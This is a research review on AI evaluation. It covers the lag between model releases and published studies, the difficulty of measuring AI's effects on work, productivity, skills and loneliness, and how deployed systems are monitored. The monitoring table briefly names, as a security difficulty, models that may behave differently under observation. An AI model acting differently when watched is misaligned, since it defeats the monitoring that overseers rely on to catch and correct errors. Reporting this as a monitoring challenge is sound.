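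*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) reports a Google trial in which 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a version that followed a structured set of steps, others used the same underlying model with minimal instructions, and no group went without a chatbot. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8 percent of the structured version's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of the others. Clinicians who read the conversations also preferred the structured version. However, their ratings did not correlate significantly with the users' own, so a developer that collects only one kind of rating could miss problems the other would reveal.

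Two other trials come closer to the original design. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but no results appear to be public. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, run from Lahore, is still recruiting. It will compare a standard chatbot with a structured one designed for people who leave out symptoms or misread the advice they get.

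## How far published evidence lags behind the systems in use

The trial of chatbots with ordinary users shows how slowly evidence arrives. The newest model it tested, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and their paper appeared in the February 2026 issue of Nature Medicine, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The evaluation lag, the time between the release of the newest model a study tests and the study's publication, was therefore about 21 months. GPT-4o was three months old when the trial began, so most of the lag came afterwards.

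### Where the time goes

Researchers first need access to the system. Anyone can open a chatbot in minutes, but the records of a hiring tool belong to the companies that make and use it, and the pymetrics study depended on a contract with the provider. Researchers may then have to wait for outcomes. The retail chain would need months to learn whether a new employee does the job well, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed a year of each patient's later spending. A randomised trial takes even longer, because researchers have to write a protocol, get ethical approval, recruit participants and follow them up. Finally, a journal has to review the paper, and if the journal rejects it, the researchers have to submit it to another and wait for a new review.

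Providers keep replacing their models while studies are being carried out and published, and how often they do so determines how much the delay matters. A two-year-old study of a hiring tool is still current if the provider hasn't changed the tool, but a two-year-old study of a chatbot probably describes a model several versions back.

Researchers also move on from models faster than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 citing papers and counted those that used each model as a research tool. Use peaked about four years after release for models from 2019 and after about 18 months for models from 2023. Part of that difference arises because the data end in 2025, too early for a 2023 model to show a four-year rise. Across the whole sample, each later release year was associated with a 27 percent shorter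 time to peak use.

Some models become unavailable soon after they are tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its models were tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and that by 17 August ten of the fifteen it named were gone from the service the researchers had used.

### Out of date before submission

Researchers often blame journals for the delay. To see how much of it journals cause, Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, split the lag at the moment a journal receives the manuscript:

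model age at publication = model age at receipt + time from receipt to publication

The sample contains 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested general-purpose language models against each other or against some standard. About three-quarters of them concern health.

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model tested | Published after a successor came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
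| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The figures for 2023 are low partly because ChatGPT had only come out in late 2022. Gabashvili found most of the earlier papers through existing reviews and most of the later ones through new searches, so the comparison between years is rough. A successor here means a later model from the same provider or product line, not necessarily one that does better on the task in the paper.

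For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could calculate the lag before and after the journal received the manuscript. The newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old at receipt, and publication took a median of 137 days more. Of the 494 articles published after a successor's release, 398 (80.6 percent) reached the journal after that release, so even immediate publication would not have kept them current. However, the time before receipt includes any months a paper spent at journals that rejected it, so peer review probably accounts for more of the delay than this split suggests.

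Gabashvili also cites a count by Kim, Landman and Sundaram of 5,343 medical papers. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months at publication, and newer releases were available for 94 percent of them. The median age was the same for the health papers in Gabashvili's own sample.

### The growing lag in medicine

Medicine has the most detailed figures. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, dated between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 296 (2.5 percent) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, including 84 randomised trials. The total includes reviews and commentaries, so the share among original studies is somewhat higher. Such designs were rarest in research on medical agents, the systems that act with the least supervision,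 at seven of 678 records.

The researchers could calculate a lag for the 5,775 records that named a datable model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in spring 2026.

Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because when researchers keep studying a model family that its provider has stopped updating, the lag grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they studied in 2023. On the fitted trend lines, the lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, but it actually grew by 0.329. Researchers' move to newer models therefore offset about 56 percent of the growth (1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56).

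These figures are probably too low, because the method assumes that researchers used the latest version of a model family released before their paper appeared. A paper from summer 2025 that names GPT-4 gets a lag of one quarter, counted from the release of GPT-4.1 that spring, even if the researchers tested the original GPT-4 from early 2023. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead assumed that everyone used the earliest version of the family they named, the lag grew about twice as fast.

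### How much better the newer models were

How much an 18-month lag matters depends on how quickly models improved in that time, so in *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in ability. They used a language model to sort through 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They then compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable one available to the public when the tests took place. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

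Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the model tested and the best available model was 10.45 points. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4 percent of those gave test dates. For all the other papers, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed testing on the day of publication, and fell to 3.83 when they assumed testing a year before.

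In the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. These papers may not be typical, partly because medical papers give a date much more often than coding papers do, and partly because researchers who record the date may choose their models more carefully. But the gap would also be small if many researchers tested fairly current models and then took about a year to publish.

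A reader who sees only the abstract may not learn that the study used an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI in general, and that the odds of this rise by 23 percent with each year of publication. In their hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with web search and reasoning turned off, and the news reports the result as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The estimate treats a general conclusion drawn from one cheap model the same as one drawn from ten leading models, although the latter is much easier to defend.

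### Slow studies or old models

Randomised trials are usually the best evidence of how a system affects people, but among original studies they lag furthest behind the systems in use. In the data that Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected, the median trial appeared 21 months after the release of the newest model it tested, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review).

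Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model contributes more to the lag in trials than the time trials take. Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62 percent) tested a model family that was no longer getting new versions, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting new versions, the lag differed by only 0.02 quarters between trials and other designs. They conclude that trials could be more current if researchers picked newer models.

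The researchers acknowledge that only 22 trials support that comparison. A bigger problem is that their measure of lag can barely detect slow research in this group. Eleven of the 22 trials name GPT-4, and the researchers date a model family by its latest release. Two GPT-4 studies that appear in the same quarter therefore get the same lag, even if one took three months and the other took two years.

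The 62 percent figure is also ambiguous. If a team began a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when the model was nearly new, and published in 2025, Bin Tareaf and colleagues would count it as a trial of a discontinued family, even though the model was current when the team chose it. They also treat the bare name "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, but ChatGPT has run on many newer models since. Half of the trials specified no version in their title or abstract, so some of the 36 may have tested a newer model.

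The other studies don't settle the question. Gabashvili's dates show that most of the models' ageing happens before a paper is submitted, but they can't separate late adoption of a model from slow research, slow writing or earlier rejections. If laborious research were the main cause, studies that relied on human judges should have tested older models than studies with automatic scoring. The median model age was 315 days with human judges and 261 days with automatic scoring, but that difference could easily be chance, and Gabashvili could classify fewer than half of the papers by scoring method.

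Some researchers clearly choose old models. Gringras and Salahshoor found 207 papers from 2025 and 2026 in which the most capable model was explicitly identified as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had been available since March 2023. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) found three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 whose newest models were 455 to 722 days old. Older models are often cheaper, which may be part of the reason, but neither study tested this.

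The best remedy depends on which cause of the lag is larger. A researcher who would otherwise test GPT-3.5 in 2026 can switch to a current model before starting, with little or no delay. That doesn't help a team whose trial takes two years, since any model it picks will be old by the end. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing such trials so that the model can change partway through. Faster peer review would help in both cases, but in most papers the model would already be out of date when review began.

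### What an old result can still show

As Gringras and Salahshoor point out, a correct result about an old model is still correct about that model after newer ones are released. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Their data therefore give no reason to dismiss negative findings as a product of outdated models. But they didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

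Newer models usually do better, but not on every task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models scored higher on average, but models from the same period differed so much that a hospital couldn't rely on the release date to choose one.

Comparing the models studied with the newest releases probably overstates how far research lags behind the systems in use. A hospital that runs a tool built on GPT-4o needs a study of GPT-4o, even if three better models have come out since. None of these lag studies recorded which models hospitals or companies were using, so they show only how far research trails the newest releases.

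The delay can be longer for scoring tools than for language models. Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in 2019 that used data on patients from 2013 to 2015, and the pymetrics findings came out more than three years after the last application in the data. Whether such results still apply depends on how much the provider has changed the tool, which outsiders usually can't see.

Different findings in the same paper can also age at different speeds. Iacono developed this idea from an audit of 40 papers and preprints that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 281 days, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a newer version. Iacono chose and coded the papers alone, aiming for variety, so these numbers don't describe research in general. Iacono also proposes a ranking of claims by how quickly they go out of date,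 which is more useful than the numbers.

Scores and rankings go out of date fastest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, OpenAI reported 33.2 percent for GPT-4o and 74.9 percent for GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. The two tests used different set-ups, so some of the gain may not be due to the model. But anyone who relied on the older score would have badly underestimated what the newer system could do. Claims that AI "cannot" do a task can soon become false for the same reason.

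Findings that explain why a system fails can stay valid much longer than those that don't. Fairness measures will conflict as long as predictions are imperfect and base rates differ between groups, and ranking patients by predicted spending will be biased as long as spending depends on access to care. In both cases it is clear what would have to change for the finding to stop applying. A pattern of errors with no known cause is less certain to persist, because the next round of training may remove it by accident.

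Findings about people may also last, since people change more slowly than software. Researchers knew about automation bias, for example, long before doctors had chatbots. But the size of such an effect depends on the system. Patients will probably keep leaving important information out of their first message, as many users did in the chatbot trial. How much this harms them depends on whether the chatbot asks for what is missing, and a newer model may be much better at that.

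Iacono has not tested the ranking, and researchers often assume, without checking, that part of their work will last. For example, *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* describes its scores as a snapshot of older model versions but says its prompts and evaluation methods should carry over to newer ones. That is plausible, but a prompt that helps one model may not help the next one.

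The direct way to find out is to repeat part of the study. Iacono recommends choosing a few cases in advance, such as the hardest or most dangerous ones, and rerunning them on a newer model before publication. Only three of the 40 papers had clearly done anything similar. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a fuller check, which repeats an earlier study with other families of models. The earlier study had used three versions of GPT to look for security flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Those models found most of the flaws but also raised many false alarms, and the new study tests whether the other families show the same pattern.

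OpenAI planned to shut down all three of the original GPT versions in 2026. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can run the old and new versions side by side. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that a study can become impossible to repeat even if its paper reports the exact model, dates and prompts. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that had used OpenAI's services and partially reproduced only two. Withdrawn models were one of several obstacles. Another was that eight studies had not named the model they used.

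A hospital that wants to apply a published result has to check that the study tested the same model version it runs. Only seven of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit identified the model precisely enough for that check. The hospital may not know its own version, because it can't always tell from a product's name which model answers. Anthropic has said, for example, that an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger certain safeguards.

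## Why effects on society are harder to measure than errors

A hospital could know which model it runs and how often that model errs, and still not know whether its patients are better off. It can count errors by comparing the model's outputs with the ground truth, but to measure an effect it has to compare what happened to people with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. The lender that refused 400 of its 1,000 applicants lacked outcomes only for those 400. A researcher measuring an effect lacks half the data for everyone, because nobody can live through the same year both with and without a chatbot.

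### Comparing users with non-users

Researchers usually fill the gap with data on other people, who did not use the system. That comparison mixes two things:

observed difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose users average U with the system and would have averaged C without it, while non-users average N. Then U − N = (U − C) + (C − N). The researcher can measure U and N but not C.

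Suppose a company's chatbot users earn $55,000 on average and its other staff earn $50,000. Chatbots raised the users' average pay by $1,000 if it would otherwise have been $54,000, but lowered it by $2,000 if it would otherwise have been $57,000. The payroll data would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true, even if it covered more employees.

The last term in the identity exists because people who choose to use a new tool tend to differ from those who don't, which economists call selection. If a researcher assigns the tool by coin toss, the term is zero on average. When that is impossible, a common substitute is difference-in-differences, which takes the gap in outcomes between the two groups after the tool arrived and subtracts the gap from before. The method works if the two groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

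### Spillovers, vanishing comparison groups and slow harms

The identity assumes that the system does not affect people who don't use it. Suppose 200 equally good people apply for 20 jobs at the retail chain, and half of them use a chatbot to polish their applications.

| | Hired, with chatbots | Hired, if nobody had one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants who use a chatbot | 15 | 10 |
| 100 applicants who don't | 5 | 10 |

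Suppose job seekers who use a chatbot are ten percentage points more likely to get a job than those who don't, but the total number of people with jobs hasn't changed. The chatbots raised users' chances by only five points and lowered everyone else's by five. Assigning the chatbots at random would have produced the same misleading ten-point gap. Effects on people who don't use a system are called spillovers. They can also be good, as when a programmer benefits from documentation that a colleague made clearer with AI. In that case, comparing users with non-users makes the system look less useful than it is.

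A second obstacle is that comparison groups become harder to find as more people use a system. Once nearly everyone uses it, the few who don't are too unusual to represent the rest. Researchers can compare the present with the past, but a lot else has changed since 2022, including interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic. A deployer can keep a comparison group for a while by introducing a system in stages, provided it plans this before everyone has access.

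Some harms also take years to appear. A firm that stops hiring graduates because AI can do their work may not miss them until the mid-2030s, when it wants people with ten years' experience. By then it will be hard to separate the effect of that decision from everything else that has happened since.

### Work

The most thorough study of chatbots and pay, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), surveyed people in Denmark in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey, in late 2024. The study linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

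Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with workers of similar age and experience in the same occupations who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage their use. Users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent more if it didn't. Older records show that these workers already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the whole premium belongs to the last term of the identity. Someone with only the 2024 figures might have attributed it to chatbots. After subtracting the earlier difference, Humlum and Vestergaard found an effect on earnings close to zero and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. The result was much the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

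In the 1980s, people who used computers at work earned noticeably more than those who didn't, and some economists attributed the difference to computer skills. DiNardo and Pischke showed in 1997 that people who used pencils at work earned a similar premium, which suggests that the higher pay at least partly reflected other differences between the workers or their jobs.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often. By December 2024, they had shifted about 4 percent of a full-time job into their newest occupation, relative to non-users. Earnings growth was 12 percentage points higher for those who switched than for other Danish employees. People often change occupation to earn more, so this difference does not measure the effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that changing occupation may lead people to use chatbots, since newcomers may find them especially useful.

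The study is weaker on spillovers because difference-in-differences compares users with non-users, so it misses effects common to both groups. Economists call this gap the "missing intercept". Some spillovers clearly exist, since ten percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had given them new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects on the pay and jobs of people who did not use chatbots. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did no worse than non-users elsewhere, and the 11 occupations' share of the economy's hours and earnings held steady at 20 percent. They also argue from a model that users can affect non-users' pay or employment only if the users' own pay or employment changes, which had not happened. That argument doesn't account for employers who cut hiring because they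 expect AI to do the work later. The steady share makes a large effect of that sort unlikely across the occupations as a whole, but young workers could still have lost pay or jobs.

In the United States, the trouble seems to be among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company that pays one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. In June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the paper reports no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers seem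 to have hired fewer young people, with little change in how many left.

The 19 percent is a shortfall relative to less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, and 0.89/1.10 is about 0.81. This comparison uses the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI, so AI's effects on those occupations can distort the result. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 young workers, and AI leads 5,000 of them to take jobs in the less exposed group instead of the more exposed one. The measured shortfall is then 9.5 percent, because 95,000/105,000 is about 0.905, although the more exposed group shrank by only 5 percent and just as many young people have jobs as before.

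Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures descriptive, "not causal estimates". They still have reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, whereas employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

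An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a relative decline of 16 percent after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. In the 2026 revision, estimates adjusted this way still show a decline but depend more on the details of the calculation. Other methods have given different results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed American occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be true, because average earnings can rise when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid recruits.

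The Danish data are relevant to the American puzzle because they record which employers adopted chatbots, while the American study identifies only which occupations could use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Either something other than AI caused most of the Danish decline, or employers hired fewer young people whether or not they had adopted chatbots. The Danish records end in December 2024, when the available models were much weaker than today's, so they can't explain why the American gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026.

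A third study, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, compares white-collar employment with its own past. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, published it with the group RAISE US in November 2026. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, so layoff figures would not include them.

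The report estimates what white-collar employment would have been without AI by extending a trend line for about seven years. If employment would have grown roughly two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than that line for any other reason, the whole shortfall against it disappears. The report is subtitled "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but it accepts that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its evidence on junior jobs is somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the whole economy it barely changed. But industries that took up AI early may also differ in other ways, as the Danish chatbot users did.

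*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that American job openings reached 4.6 percent in October, their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. Hiring did not pick up, however, so the rise in openings had not yet helped job seekers.

### Productivity

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that at first avoided selection by deciding at random when programmers could use AI. It recruited experienced programmers who maintain open-source software, and each listed tasks in advance so that AI could be allowed or disallowed for each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

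The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed matters outside programming too, because anyone who says that AI saves them time is estimating how long the job would have taken without it. The programmers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such overestimation as one possible reason Danish workers reported large time savings while their pay stayed the same. Overestimation can't be the whole reason, because the Danish workers also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

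METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

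Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that some people took the second row as proof of an 18 percent boost. METR itself considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

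Random assignment can balance only the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will correctly show that AI saves no time on the other seven. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more of the people who least wanted to work without AI.

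Nobody knows by how much the estimates are too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, raises the overall speedup from about 6 percent to about 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately set high. Selection probably affected the first trial too. One of its developers, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. So the 19 percent slowdown may also have been too pessimistic for these developers' work as a whole, though they still misjudged AI's effect on the measured tasks.

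The second trial had other problems that more accurate timing wouldn't fix. Developers often did something else while an AI agent worked, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or used it to write more tests and documentation. One developer never finished any of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

METR is considering several new designs. It could give all developers the same fixed tasks, which would prevent them from withholding any, but METR would learn less about their real work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but then even more enthusiasts might refuse to join. Records of ordinary AI use are plentiful and cheap, but METR (2026) notes in a survey report that they typically have selection bias too.

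Even a perfect trial would measure only how long a task takes. The effect on anyone else depends on how workers use the time they save. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots had also created new tasks. Of those related to AI, 35 percent involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Data on pay and hours don't measure whether customers, pupils or patients benefited.

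### Learning and skill

A student who uses a chatbot can hand in better homework but learn less from it. To find out what the student has learned, a researcher has to test the student without the chatbot and compare the score with those of similar students who never had one.

Students choose how much to use a chatbot, so comparing the grades of heavy and light users doesn't show how chatbots affect grades. If struggling students use chatbots most, heavy users can have worse grades even if chatbots help, and if the keenest students use them most, chatbots can look more helpful than they are. Even a randomised trial can't yet measure the slowest effects. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out is now ten, so no one can compare adults who grew up with chatbots to adults who didn't.

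Skills that people already have may fade more quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. Doctors there still did some examinations without the software. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

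Doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. The study can't establish this, because it had no clinics that went without the software over the same six months. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. The explanation is also open to some doubt because even with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had found before it arrived. If the software helps doctors find growths and nothing else had changed, the rate with it should have been at least 28.4 percent.

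If the doctors did lose some skill, though, a clinic that compared examinations only after the software arrived would see 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it, and conclude that it helped. Yet patients in both groups would be worse off than before. The examinations without AI would be a poor comparison group because AI had already affected the doctors who performed them, much as chatbots affected the applicants who didn't use them. Six months of data also can't show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

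### Companionship

Selection is just as much of a problem in studies of people who use chatbots as friends. A survey might find that teenagers who do so are lonelier than those who don't, but that would not show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots this way.

A finding that people who befriend chatbots are lonelier than others has at least three possible explanations. Talking to AI may make people lonelier, for instance by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may be more likely to try it. Or something else, such as an illness or a move to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. The finding doesn't even rule out that AI helps. Suppose people who befriend a chatbot would score 7 out of 10 for loneliness without it and 6 with it, while everyone else scores 4. The chatbot lowers its users' loneliness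 by one point, but they still score two points higher than everyone else.

Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people several times, starting before they first befriend a chatbot. Even then, results for teenagers would be hard to interpret, because their friendships change a great deal whatever technology they use. And if a teenager spends evenings with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend may be the one who becomes lonelier, but researchers would count that friend as a non-user.

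### Effects already present, or still to come

The total effect remains unknown in all four areas. Two common interpretations are that AI is already changing society a great deal but the usual statistics don't measure it, and that most of the change has yet to happen.

AI may have effects on society that official records leave out. Danish pay and hours hardly changed, but surveys found new tasks, new rules and new work for people who had never used a chatbot. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour statistics are poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technologies. Averages can also hide a large effect on a small group, such as 22-year-olds looking for office work. METR's trial lost the developers who expected the most from AI, and AI may well have affected them the most.

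In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change more slowly, at a pace set by people and organisations. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Humlum and Vestergaard also see signs of a familiar pattern, the productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation and see the returns only later.

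Neither reading has to be right everywhere. The hidden-effects reading looks weak for average pay and hours in Denmark up to the end of 2024, because the researchers had complete records and found almost no effect even among the heaviest users. A large effect may already be under way for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, if AI caused the gap. Some effects may also be small and stay small.

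Better data could distinguish between these possibilities because they imply different timing. If large effects are already present, more detailed records of the past four years should reveal them, with the biggest changes where people adopted AI earliest and used it most. If institutions are holding the effects back, early adopters should look much like everyone else until they reorganise, and then diverge. For example, a firm that bought chatbots in 2023 but kept its old procedures should differ from one that redesigned its jobs around them, even if both use the same model.

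To check this, researchers would need records of when each organisation adopted AI, which systems it used and when it changed its procedures. They would need to link those records to pay, hiring, errors and work quality, for both users and non-users, from before adoption until years afterwards. The Danish study has some of these data, and extending it past 2024 would show whether its null result still holds with better models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their payroll figures every month, but the figures would be far more informative if they showed which employers use AI. To measure effects on skills, hospitals and schools could regularly test how people perform without AI, and include some clinics or classes that have never had it.

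No data could refute the claim that AI's effects are delayed unless its supporters say how long the delay should last. Otherwise, they can explain any absence of effects by saying that institutions need more time. If firms that rebuilt their work around AI still resemble their competitors five years later, it will be more plausible that the effect on them was small.

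## Monitoring and incident reports after release

Even without a comparison group, a deployer can find out whether its system makes more mistakes this month than last. It needs records of what the system did, a way to check some of them, and someone with the authority to act. Monitoring can find errors while the system that made them is still in use, which published studies rarely do, but it can't show how people would have fared without the system.

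### How a hospital might watch a system

Take the hospital whose doctors use a language model to summarise patients' notes. A basic monitoring routine has five steps:

1. The software stores every input and output, with the date, the version of the model and any changes the doctor made.
2. Each week, staff draw a random sample of the summaries.
3. A person or an automatic grader compares each sampled summary with the notes it came from.
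4. An analyst compares the week's error rate and mix of patients with a baseline from an earlier period. A lasting change in either is drift.
5. If the system has got worse, someone corrects the affected records, restricts its use or switches it off.

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of what practitioners find difficult about these steps. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. The catalogue doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or test which methods work.

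An AI product often runs on several companies' machines, and each company keeps only its own part of the log. For example, a hospital may store the final summary while the provider stores the model's version number. Some use is missing from the hospital's logs because staff ask chatbots questions through their personal accounts. Logs can also contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, which limits what outside researchers can learn from them.

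The sample has to be random because the errors people report are not representative of all errors. A workshop participant pointed out that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Checking a summary against the notes takes minutes, but for many systems, including the retail chain's hiring tool, the correct answers become known late or never.

Workshop participants also described uncertainty about what to do once an alarm goes off. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit that works with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. At a conference in November 2026, he urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the authority to override the tool at once, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare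 it safe to use again.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, according to what the organisation wants to know:

| Category | Question | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missing ground truth, no agreed baselines, drift that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Scattered logs, indirect costs such as human labour |
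| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to the people who use it? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how their behaviour changes |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Changing rules, little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
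| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures, harms that incident logs miss, open-weight models |

Relative to the other categories, human factors came up far more in the workshops than in the literature, so researchers may have neglected them. That would fit the evidence on chatbots and patients, where much of the trouble arose in their conversations.

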